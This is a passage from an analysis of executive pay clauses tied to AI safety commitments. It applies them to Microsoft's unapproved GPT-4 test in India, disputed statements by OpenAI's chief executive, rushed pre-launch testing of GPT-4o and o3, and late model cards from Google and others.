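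Microsoft's admission is enough evidence for a penalty under the standard set out earlier. Microsoft had no obvious reason to confirm the test after denying it unless the test had happened. A real pay committee would also want the internal emails, because the public admission doesn't show whether someone knowingly skipped the DSB or failed to ask whether the test needed its approval. Under the approval clause, that difference affects only the size of the penalty.

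The clause has no materiality requirement, so Microsoft could not defend itself by showing that the test did little damage. A committee would still have to decide how seriously to take the breach. The best argument for a substantial penalty is that the complaints from November resembled the problems that embarrassed Microsoft in February, as Windows Central noted at the time. After the February conversations, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat. If the DSB had reviewed the model before anyone in India used it, it might have found the problem and asked for such a limit earlier. It might also have missed the problem, because the strangest behaviour appeared only in long conversations.

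Thezvi argues that the test had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into the text that developers use to train later models. This seems a weak basis for a penalty. Far more people wrote about the chatbot in February 2023 than in November 2022, so the name would probably have entered the training data anyway.

Microsoft could reduce the pay of whoever ordered the test, but the press accounts do not name that person. The obvious candidate by role is the executive in charge of Bing, or whoever that executive authorised to choose the test market. The clause also covers the engineers who switched the model on for users, since they deployed it. They may never have heard of the DSB, or a manager may have assured them that the review was complete. The word "may" in the clause allows Microsoft to spare them, but also to penalise an engineer and spare the executive. A drafter could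 prevent that by limiting the clause to people with authority to launch a product.

### When a partner breaks the rule

OpenAI had as much interest in the DSB's approval as Microsoft did, and the model was OpenAI's. But OpenAI could not have used the approval clause, because a pay clause can affect only people the company pays, and no OpenAI employee is reported to have run the test.

The DSB's rule suggests that OpenAI did not deploy GPT-4 by giving Microsoft access to it, though one could argue that it did. The rule treats downstream deployment as a separate event that needs its own review. There may not have been a clear moment at which OpenAI handed the model over, since it develops its frontier models on Microsoft's computers.

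A penalty for supplying the model could also fall on the wrong people. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. This fits a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), that OpenAI warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing too quickly. If both accounts are right, a pay clause at OpenAI that covered the launch itself would punish people who had argued against it.

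OpenAI's own failure, if there was one, came after the test had started. By December at least one employee knew that Microsoft had broken the rule, but management apparently had not told the directors. None of the five model clauses requires anyone to report a partner's breach. A drafter could add that duty with a clause like this: "The company may reduce the pay of a responsible executive who learns that a partner has deployed a model without a required sign-off and does not promptly tell the board."

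Such a clause would have to specify who must report, because otherwise everyone who heard a rumour about India would have had to report it or risk losing shares. The duty would most naturally fall on OpenAI's members of the DSB and on the executive who managed the relationship with Microsoft. They would have known whether the DSB had approved the model, and they had regular access to the directors or to someone with such access. The employee who spoke to McCauley would not be penalised in any case, having told a director.

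The companies could instead agree by contract that each would apply its own approval clause whenever the DSB found that its staff had broken the joint rule. The British rule on replacement awards is a partial precedent, since it lets one bank's finding lower the pay of another bank's employee. Under such an agreement, Microsoft could not have ignored the breach while OpenAI complained.

Such an agreement would be hard to enforce between unequal partners. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Even if they had a contractual right to demand penalties, OpenAI's managers would have had good reasons not to start a dispute over a search test in India. Microsoft's representatives on the DSB would also have had to vote against their own colleagues.

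A stricter option is to add a partner's breach to the list of events in the incident clause, so that every executive officer at OpenAI loses a fixed share of pay when Microsoft launches a model without approval. OpenAI would then have a strong incentive to control access, for example by keeping the model on a restricted system until the DSB had voted. But the executives would lose money only if the breach became known, so an executive who had heard about India in November 2022 could have protected his own pay and his colleagues' by keeping quiet. The reporting duty is meant to prevent such silence and looks like the better choice, even though it does nothing to stop the partner.

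### Whether silence is a false account

The misstatement clause requires a false account of safety compliance. Altman's reported silence about India does not easily fit that wording, because someone who says nothing about a subject gives no account of it.

Securities law offers a way to extend the clause by distinguishing pure silence from a half-truth, a true statement that misleads people because of what it leaves out. Suppose Altman told the directors in December that GPT-4 was going through the DSB's review and that the process was working well. The first part might have been true, but the statement would have misled anyone who did not know that people in India were already using the model. If he instead spent the meeting on hiring and budgets, his silence about India would not have made anything he said misleading. The public accounts do not record what he said about the DSB's review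 of GPT-4 itself, so they do not show whether he told a half-truth or stayed silent, but minutes or slides from the meeting might.

To penalize silence, a committee would also have to establish that Altman knew about the test, since he could not disclose what he had not heard. The clause does not require intent for a false statement, because the speaker chose to make the claim and could have checked it. Reports conflict on whether Altman knew. Both *The New Yorker* and Hagey's book describe him as having failed to tell the board, which implies that he did. But Madhyamam reports that Microsoft's move "was also not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time". It also reports that OpenAI advised against the test, so somebody there must have known that Microsoft was considering it. A safety researcher or a partnership manager may have given the advice, with Microsoft ignoring it and the news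 taking weeks to reach OpenAI's leadership.

On this evidence, the misstatement clause would not support a penalty for not telling the board about the test. It is still worrying that the directors heard about it by accident. Whatever the reason, they could not supervise a safety process if nobody told them when it had failed.

### The three features and GPT-4 Turbo

The reported statement about the three features fits the misstatement clause almost exactly. Altman made it to the board, it concerned a safety approval, and it was specific enough to check. If the DSB had approved only one feature, the statement was false, and the clause would apply even if he had misunderstood a briefing. The statement was probably also material, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 and a reasonable director would want to know that two disputed features still lacked approval. A director who thought the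 DSB had already examined them would have had less reason to ask questions.

But the public evidence is thin. Hagey's account relies on insiders, and Toner's public accusation in 2024 was more general. This would justify an investigation and a freeze on vesting, but not a penalty, which should require a document, an admission or supported testimony. The DSB should have a record of what it approved and when, so a committee with access to that record and the board's minutes could probably decide the question in a day. It would mainly have to be careful about the word "approved", since Altman might say that the DSB had agreed to the features in principle and still had to finish the paperwork.

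The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is stronger. Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, and she had checked the claim with the lawyer best placed to know. Both she and McCauley may have reasons to be unsympathetic to Altman, since Murati now runs a rival company and McCauley voted to dismiss him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* also reports Murati's wider complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. This fits her account of the conversation but cannot corroborate it, because it comes from the same witness. McCauley's testimony may not be independent either, because she may have learned about the conversation from Murati or Kwon. Kwon's account, or an email from the time, would be better evidence.

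Even if Murati's testimony is entirely accurate, the misstatement clause may not apply, because it covers statements to the board, a regulator or the public, and she was the chief technology officer. Larkfield's false test summary fell outside the clause for the same reason. The clause would cover the claim if Altman repeated it to the directors, but Molo said he told "others". The allegation with the best public evidence therefore falls outside the wording, and the evidence is weaker for the allegation that fits it.

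A drafter could extend the clause to cover false statements to anyone whose job is to enforce a safety rule. This would include Murati if she was responsible for sending models to the DSB. It would also avoid the main danger of removing the limit altogether, which is that every careless remark between colleagues could become a pay case.

The approval clause might also apply to GPT-4 Turbo. If the rules required a DSB review and OpenAI released the model without one, OpenAI could reduce the pay of whoever ordered the release. It is unclear whether the model needed a review or whether it got one. GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of a model that the DSB had already reviewed, so someone could have believed in good faith that it did not need another. The chief executive also allegedly cited the legal department in saying that the rule did not apply. A release manager who relied on that would have broken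 the approval clause because of what her chief executive told her. The rule would be safer if only the DSB could grant an exemption, in writing.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed Molo's facts were true. Still, the same reasoning supports leaving materiality out of the approval clause, because a chief executive who may skip the review whenever the model proves harmless will skip it whenever he expects the model to be harmless.

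### Microsoft's denial

In a statement to the *New York Times*, Microsoft publicly denied that GPT-4 had been part of the tests in India, then confirmed that it had. This falsehood is better documented than anything Altman is alleged to have said. Because Roose was asking about a skipped safety approval, the denial was in effect a claim that Microsoft had not broken the rule. The misstatement clause therefore covers the spokesperson who gave the statement, whatever he believed, but covers his supervisor only if the supervisor knew or was wilfully blind.

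That is an unsatisfactory way to assign blame. Spokespeople generally rely on what the product team tells them, and there is no public evidence that Shaw knew the denial was wrong. The person who gave him the wrong information, if someone did, made a false statement only to a colleague. A sensible committee would use its discretion to spare Shaw and look for the source, but the clause as drafted would not allow it to penalize that person unless they supervised Shaw.

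The denial also reveals a flaw in the materiality test, which depends on whether a reasonable director would have delayed a release or asked for more safeguards. By June 2024 GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year, so no release depended on Microsoft's answer. Read literally, the test would let a company lie about any model it had already launched. A better test for statements made after a release is whether the truth would have led a reasonable director to investigate the breach or change the approval process.

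Microsoft's 2023 paper is harder to judge. In it, the company told the British government that it had used the DSB's review process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". That is literally true if the DSB reviewed GPT-4 before its main release. But a reader would naturally assume that the review came before the public used the model, and the passage does not mention the test in India. Since a doubtful case should normally end without a penalty, the misstatement clause probably does not apply. Such a clause would also encourage carefully worded half-truths like this one.

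### Whose pay each clause could reduce

The table covers the India test, the disputed statements and GPT-4 Turbo together. It is based on the assumption that both companies had adopted all five clauses before November 2022.

| Trigger | At Microsoft | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whoever ordered the India test, probably the executive in charge of Bing or a deputy | Nobody for India. For GPT-4 Turbo, whoever ordered the release, if it needed a review and did not get one |
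| Publication | Nobody | Nobody |
| Misstatement | The spokesperson who denied the test, and any supervisor who knew the denial was false | The chief executive, if records confirm that he misinformed the board about the three features |
| Risk-management | The executive in charge of Bing, and possibly the president and the chief technology officer | The chief executive, the executive responsible for the Microsoft partnership, and members of the DSB who knew and did too little |
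| Incident | Nobody | Nobody |

The publication clause does not apply because neither company had promised to publish a particular safety document by a date connected with the test. The incident clause does not apply because an unapproved release is not on its list.

The risk-management clause covers the most people. In 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired the council that oversaw responsible AI at the company. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either man knew about the test beforehand. A committee could still ask whether they should have had a system to prevent product teams from launching a model before the DSB had voted.

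At OpenAI, the pay committee could find a material failure under the clause without settling the argument about Altman's silence. If he knew about the test in India, he failed to tell the directors about a breach of a central safety rule. If he did not know, OpenAI had no reliable way to bring such a breach to its chief executive, and the committee would have to decide who was responsible for that. The size of the penalty and the person penalized might differ between the two cases.

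It would also need the authority to act on its finding. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days after pressure from staff and Microsoft, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him soon left the board. The company then commissioned an investigation, which produced no written report, according to thezvi's summary of the *New Yorker* article. Directors who tried only to cut his pay might have met less resistance, but they would still have been judging a chief executive whom most of the staff supported, over a breach by the company's largest investor.

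## Shortened safety testing before OpenAI launches

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before launching it in May 2024, did the same for o3 before its launch in April 2025, and approved both models, whereas Microsoft ran its test in India without a required approval. People involved in OpenAI's tests complained that the company had allowed too little time. But OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing time, so a pay committee could have penalised someone for the rush only if it judged that the company had failed to manage the risks properly.

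### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to meet the May launch date that the company's leaders had set, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The story relies on three people who withheld their names for fear of retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought.

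Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the *Post* that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the paper that a week had been enough to complete them. But he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

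The representative also said that in April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team had held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that the group would have limited time to analyse them.

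OpenAI also tested the model outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers tested versions of the model between early March and late June 2024. This supports Held's statement that the company had tested the model extensively, although some of this testing came after the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that OpenAI also delayed the model's voice function for more safety tests.

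Held told the *Post* that OpenAI would allow more time in future, but she did not say how much.

### Days for o3

Nine months later, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Her article, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), cites eight people familiar with the tests. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a person testing o3 called the new approach "reckless".

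OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work faster and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The point about speed is fair, because a computer can run overnight a test that once took a team several weeks. But automated tests do not help with dangers that nobody has written a test for, and those may be the ones that took two months to find in GPT-4.

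METR partly supported the complaint on the record. It said that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" using only simple software to help the model carry out tasks, and that it expected the model to score higher with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. This confirms that one outside group was short of time, but doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

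Criddle's sources raised two further concerns. OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is finished, and then improved the model before release. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. The company had also promised to test how dangerous its models could become if fine-tuned for misuse, for example by training a special version to be good at virology. Criddle reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent and with an older, weaker model.

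### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI sets out its rules for these tests in its safety framework. It launched GPT-4o under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and o3 under version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Beta, December 2023 (GPT-4o) | Version 2, April 2025 (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI must test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment |
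| Minimum length of tests | None | None |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Fine-tuning for misuse | Yes | Depends on the access users will have, for example if OpenAI releases the weights |
| Who reviews the results | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The same |

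Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Neither version sets a minimum number of days for the tests or the review. A week of testing therefore broke no explicit rule, and a much shorter period wouldn't have broken one either if the team had finished every required test.

The approval clause would not have triggered a penalty either. Under both versions, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate gives the required sign-off, so the chief executive's decision to launch a model on a certain day is also the approval. The clause could apply only if someone launched a model without his authority, and nobody has alleged that about GPT-4o or o3.

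*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) is harsher on version 2. Parts of the framework are still specific enough to use in a pay clause. Before deploying a frontier model, OpenAI must run a set of automated tests, compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. A committee could check whether the report existed on the day of the launch. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the group reviewed o3's results and found the model below the "High" threshold in all three risk categories.

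A failure to test fine-tuned models is a more promising basis for a penalty than the number of days spent testing. In the beta, OpenAI said it would run its tests on versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Yet its safety report for o3-mini, released while the beta was in force, gave a fine-tuned result only for the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI told Criddle that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was transparent about its methods. It may also have tested fine-tuned versions of o3-mini without publishing the results. If it did not test them, it failed to do what it had said it would, however long the testing lasted.

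The answer is less clear for o3 because OpenAI changed its framework before the release. Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025, four days after Criddle's article, so at least some of the testing took place under the beta. o3 was released under version 2, which gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune, but OpenAI kept o3's weights private. A pay committee would have to decide whether the relevant conduct was the missing test or the launch. A drafter could avoid this problem by specifying that the framework in force when testing starts applies until the model is released.

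OpenAI also promised in version 2 to investigate reported violations of the framework and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". That could include a pay cut, although OpenAI does not mention one. An employee who complained only that a week of testing was too short would have trouble relying on this promise, because she could not point to a rule the company had broken.

### What later lawsuits add

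Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT, and some suits include claims about testing. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* names the company and Altman as defendants. The Raine family's lawyers told Time that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months. The plaintiffs in another suit blame a 17-year-old's death on an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing", according to Fortune (2025).

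Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), go further and allege that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week. If the plaintiffs could prove this, a pay committee would know who was responsible for the rush, but a complaint only sets out what they hope to prove. On the testing itself, both complaints quote the employee who spoke to the *Post* about the launch party, so they do not independently support that employee's account. The *Post* did not report that OpenAI had ever scheduled months of tests for GPT-4o. Held denied in 2024 that the company cut corners.

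If a court in one of these cases ordered OpenAI to hand over the testing schedule and the emails about the launch date, a committee would no longer have to rely on anonymous accounts.

The lawsuits also concern a different danger from the one in the *Post*'s story. The preparedness tests covered risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so another month of them might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a teenager in distress. The deaths matter more under the incident clause, because every executive officer would lose pay if a court found that ChatGPT had contributed to one, however long OpenAI had tested the model.

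### Was it a material failure of risk management?

That leaves the risk-management clause, which depends on the pay committee's judgement.

For GPT-4o, the committee could establish the basic facts without relying only on anonymous critics, because OpenAI's own representative conceded that the tests took one week and that the timing was poor. The most worrying fact is the short notice given to the Safety Advisory Group. A company can speed up tests by hiring more evaluators, but a small group of reviewers still needs time to read and debate the results. OpenAI had also set the launch date before it knew what the tests would find, and employees complained about the schedule at the time.

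On the other hand, the team had practised the tests beforehand and finished them. OpenAI also had a fallback plan for responding to a bad result without cancelling the launch, but it would have worked only if the team had noticed the problem within the week and the reviewers had understood it in time.

GPT-4o's pass is weaker evidence in OpenAI's favor if the test was rushed. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous. A long test catches 18 of them and a rushed test catches 8, and neither fails any safe models. After the long test, 982 models pass, of which 2 (about 0.2%) are dangerous. After the rushed test, 992 pass, of which 12 (about 1.2%) are dangerous. Almost every model passes either test, but one that passed the rushed test is about six times as likely to be dangerous. Employees could therefore expect GPT-4o to pass and still think the process had failed,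 without contradicting themselves.

A reasonable director who knew all this in April 2024 might have asked for another week or two, or she might have been satisfied with the fallback plan. I think a committee could defend either decision on GPT-4o.

The case against OpenAI is stronger for o3 than for GPT-4o in that the company had already admitted rushing GPT-4o and said it would allow more time. Rushing GPT-4o was easier to excuse as a first mistake with a new procedure. But the evidence for o3 is weaker, because OpenAI admitted only that its tests had become faster and claimed that they were still thorough. The reported testing times also aren't directly comparable, since the week for GPT-4o was the preparedness team's own testing period, while the "less than a week" for o3 applied to some testers. The evidence on o3 would justify an investigation and a freeze on vesting, and the company's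 records could then show how much time each team had.

The misstatement clause probably does not apply to either launch. Held's claim that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" is an opinion about the process, and her colleague admitted the main facts of that process in the same article. Heidecke's claim of a "good balance" is even harder to prove false.

### A minimum test window

A company could make the question easier by promising a fixed amount of time. The clause might read:

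> Before customers can use a new frontier model, the company must give every team that tests it for severe risks at least 30 days with a near-final version. It must then give the safety reviewers at least five working days with the results. A committee of directors may shorten either period, but only in writing before the release, after recording its reasons and the head of testing's opinion. If the company releases the model without the full periods or the committee's waiver, it may reduce the pay of whoever set the release date and whoever approved the release.

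The 30-day minimum is somewhat arbitrary. It would have been too short to find the GPT-4 dangers that emerged after two months. But a company that releases several models a year could not easily test each one for six months, and if the minimum were that long, the directors would probably waive it every time. Reviewers get a separate period because of GPT-4o, where even a longer test might have left the Safety Advisory Group with only a day or two at the end.

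Directors should decide whether to waive the minimum, because a chief executive who could waive it himself would be in the same position as under the current framework. They would need to decide before the release, since a waiver written afterwards would only excuse a release that had already happened.

The words "near-final version" also matter. If the clause counted tests on any version of the model, OpenAI could argue that testing of GPT-4o began in early March, when the first outside red-teamers received it. If it required the exact version customers would get, every small correction would restart the 30 days. One solution is to let teams test a near-final version, repeat the automated tests on the finished one, and restart the period only if a score rises by more than an agreed margin.

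| Launch | Reported testing time | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | No breach, if the reviewers also had five days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the catastrophic-risk tests | Breach, unless directors had granted a waiver |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Breach, unless directors had granted a waiver |

No public account mentions a waiver from the directors for either launch, but OpenAI had no minimum to waive. The April 2024 agreement with Murati and other leaders would not count as a waiver because they were managers. If the clause had been in force, OpenAI might have shown the directors the fallback plan and asked for a waiver, and they might well have agreed. In that case, nobody would have lost pay under the clause, but OpenAI would have had a dated record of the reasons for the rush and the head of testing's opinion of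 it. A committee looking into the launch later would then have had much better evidence than the *Post* had.

The clause measures testing time, which is only loosely related to test quality. A company could comply by giving two junior testers a month with the model, and OpenAI's many evaluators may have learned more in their week. The clause should therefore also require a waiver for any test that the company's framework promised and the team did not run. That would cover the missing fine-tuning and make it harder to fill the 30 days with easy tests.

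Outsiders would also need a way to check how long testing lasted. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for outside testers, including confidentiality, access and payment. It does not promise them a minimum amount of time, and OpenAI reviews what they write before they publish it. Even without adopting a pay clause, a developer could state in each system card how many days each testing team had. This would give journalists information they previously had to get from eight anonymous sources.

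### Who would lose pay

Most of the people who spoke to reporters had little power over the schedule. Cutting testers' pay after a rushed test would punish them for a decision they may have opposed and give them a reason to call the test adequate.

| Role | Risk-management clause | Minimum-window clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever set the launch date | Yes, if the committee finds a material failure | Yes |
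| Preparedness team and outside testers | Generally no | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Possibly, if members endorsed results they had not had time to read | No |
| The chief executive or delegate who approved the launch | Yes, if the committee finds a material failure | Yes |

The *Post* says only that OpenAI's "leaders" set the date for GPT-4o. It identifies Murati as one of those who agreed to the fallback plan, but she may have been responding to a deadline that someone else had imposed. A pay committee would need the internal emails to find out who set the date.

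Responsibility for the approval would be easier to assign. Under both versions of the framework, the chief executive makes the final decision unless he delegates it. The risk-management clause would therefore cover Altman because of his role, even if another executive chose the date. If he had delegated the decision, the minimum-window clause would apply to the delegate, and to Altman only if he had set the date. To prevent a chief executive from avoiding a penalty by delegating, a drafter could make him responsible for every launch his delegate approves.

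The head of the preparedness team is a harder case. At GPT-4o's launch, the team's representative accepted a tight schedule, warned the reviewers about it and arranged a fallback. Someone who does this has done much of what a safety clause should encourage, but has also helped make a rushed launch possible. The minimum-window clause would protect the head of the team as long as he gave the directors his honest opinion before they decided on a waiver. If he told them a week was plenty but believed it was too short, the misstatement clause could apply instead.

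## Late safety documents from Google, xAI and others

Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a document, whereas outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources to learn how long OpenAI tested its models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its safety framework in August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline. Although Google's delay may have mattered more, the publication clause fits xAI's much better, because Google had promised to report on its new models but had never said when.

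### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

On 25 March 2025 Google made an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about its safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental.

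On 16 April Google launched a "preview" of the model and published a six-page card with it. The preview was essentially the same model as the experimental version, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

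On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they objected to the delay, the lack of detail in the card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government testers had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

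### Whether Google had promised a date

In the July 2023 commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Google and six other companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The Seoul signatories committed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", according to the text that AGORA archived. Google had also agreed in October 2023 to follow a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, which has a reporting clause with almost the same wording as the Seoul one. None of these reporting clauses contains a date.

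The White House commitments were in force since the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues replaced them. They also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google was advertising it as a model beyond the current frontier.

Google's critics could argue that the White House text implies a date for publishing the reports. The companies acknowledged in the text that users should understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, but anyone who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March had no report to read. The introduction describes a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, and it treats publishing test results as part of that duty. The reports were also to include the results of tests of the model's fitness for deployment, which a company should have by release day because it needs them to decide whether to release the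 model.

Some AI safety commentators defended Google, pointing out that it had promised to publish a report but not to do so on the day of release, and that other developers, such as Meta and xAI, disclosed less. Critics answered that when a company promises to inform the public, people assume it will do so in time to be useful. If Google had wanted a month or two after each release, it could have said so when it signed.

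The critics probably have the better account of what governments and the public expected in 2023 and 2024. A pay committee would still have to side with Google, because the publication clause depends on the date the company promised, and Google had not promised one. Google's statement on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming" confirmed in writing that it meant to publish one, but the statement would have been just as true if the card had appeared in July.

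Even a promise to publish "at release" might not have been enough, because Google used three labels for the same model. The card was 22 days late if release means the first day that anyone could use the model, on time if it means the preview, and early if it means the final version. The White House wording supports the first reading, since the companies wrote of "public releases" and Google had opened the experimental version to everyone. But unless the clause defines release by who has access, a company can change the deadline by choosing a different label.

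The lawmakers seem to have seen this problem. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to commit to a set timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers and government agencies involved. With that definition and timetable, it would have been clear how the publication clause applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### External testers

PauseAI based its case mainly on two other Seoul commitments. It argued that Google broke the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, because the first card came out weeks after the release and did not mention external testing. Such a breach is hard to prove from the date of a document. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the signatories had agreed only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate".

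PauseAI also argues that Google explicitly broke its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. In April, Google avoided direct questions from Fortune about this. In August, it told Time that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, but only after the release on 25 March. It also named three outside groups that had received the model.

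So Google did explain, about five months after the release and under pressure. The Seoul text sets no deadline for the explanation, and a company could perhaps satisfy it with a general description of its testing process. The publication clause wouldn't apply anyway, because the companies had promised an explanation rather than a document.

The misstatement clause comes closer to applying. On the day of the letter, Google DeepMind told Fortune that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that the Institute had tested the model before the public used it. The statement can be literally true if development continued after March, and Google told Time the actual sequence for an article published the same day. A committee would have trouble showing that Google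 had made a false statement, although the spokesperson could easily have avoided the ambiguity by adding the date.

### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

OpenAI released deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later. Nolan and Kahn treat this as the same failure as Google's. The outcome under a pay clause would also be the same, because OpenAI had signed the same promises, which set no deadline.

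OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Under the Seoul definition, a frontier model must match or exceed the most advanced models, so OpenAI's reason is a serious one.

The White House text is less helpful to OpenAI. It limits the promise to models more powerful than "any currently released models" and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "currently" means July 2023, any later model that beats those examples is covered, which probably includes GPT-4.1, but if it means the day of each new release, GPT-4.1 is not covered. The second reading seems more natural for a promise about the frontier, which keeps advancing. It also means that a company with a stronger model on sale can release weaker ones without a report, including some that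 would have been the most capable in the world a year earlier.

Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it was about as short and vague as Google's, according to Nolan. A clause based only on the publication date would not penalise Meta but might penalise Google for a document of similar quality.

Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had run further ones. It published a new card a week later, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, concludes that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google's framework required new evaluations after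 a material increase in performance, but the dispute is over whether the update was a new model. A drafter could avoid that question by requiring a new or revised card whenever an agreed test score rises by more than a fixed amount.

### The Paris deadline for safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories accepted one clear deadline. They committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which the organisers had scheduled for 10 and 11 February 2025, according to IFOW, a British research institute. That gave the companies almost nine months to write the document.

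METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows how far the sixteen original signatories had got.

| Status in early 2025 | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Finished framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft | xAI |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

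So at most nine of the sixteen could have met the deadline with a finished document. OpenAI had published its framework more than a year early, and it also released a report on its voluntary commitments three days before the summit (OpenAI, 2025).

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter than METR, which listed the documents that existed without endorsing their content. The Midas Project checked the documents against what the companies had agreed to put in them. It found that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every component of the promise, and it gave six of them an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework.

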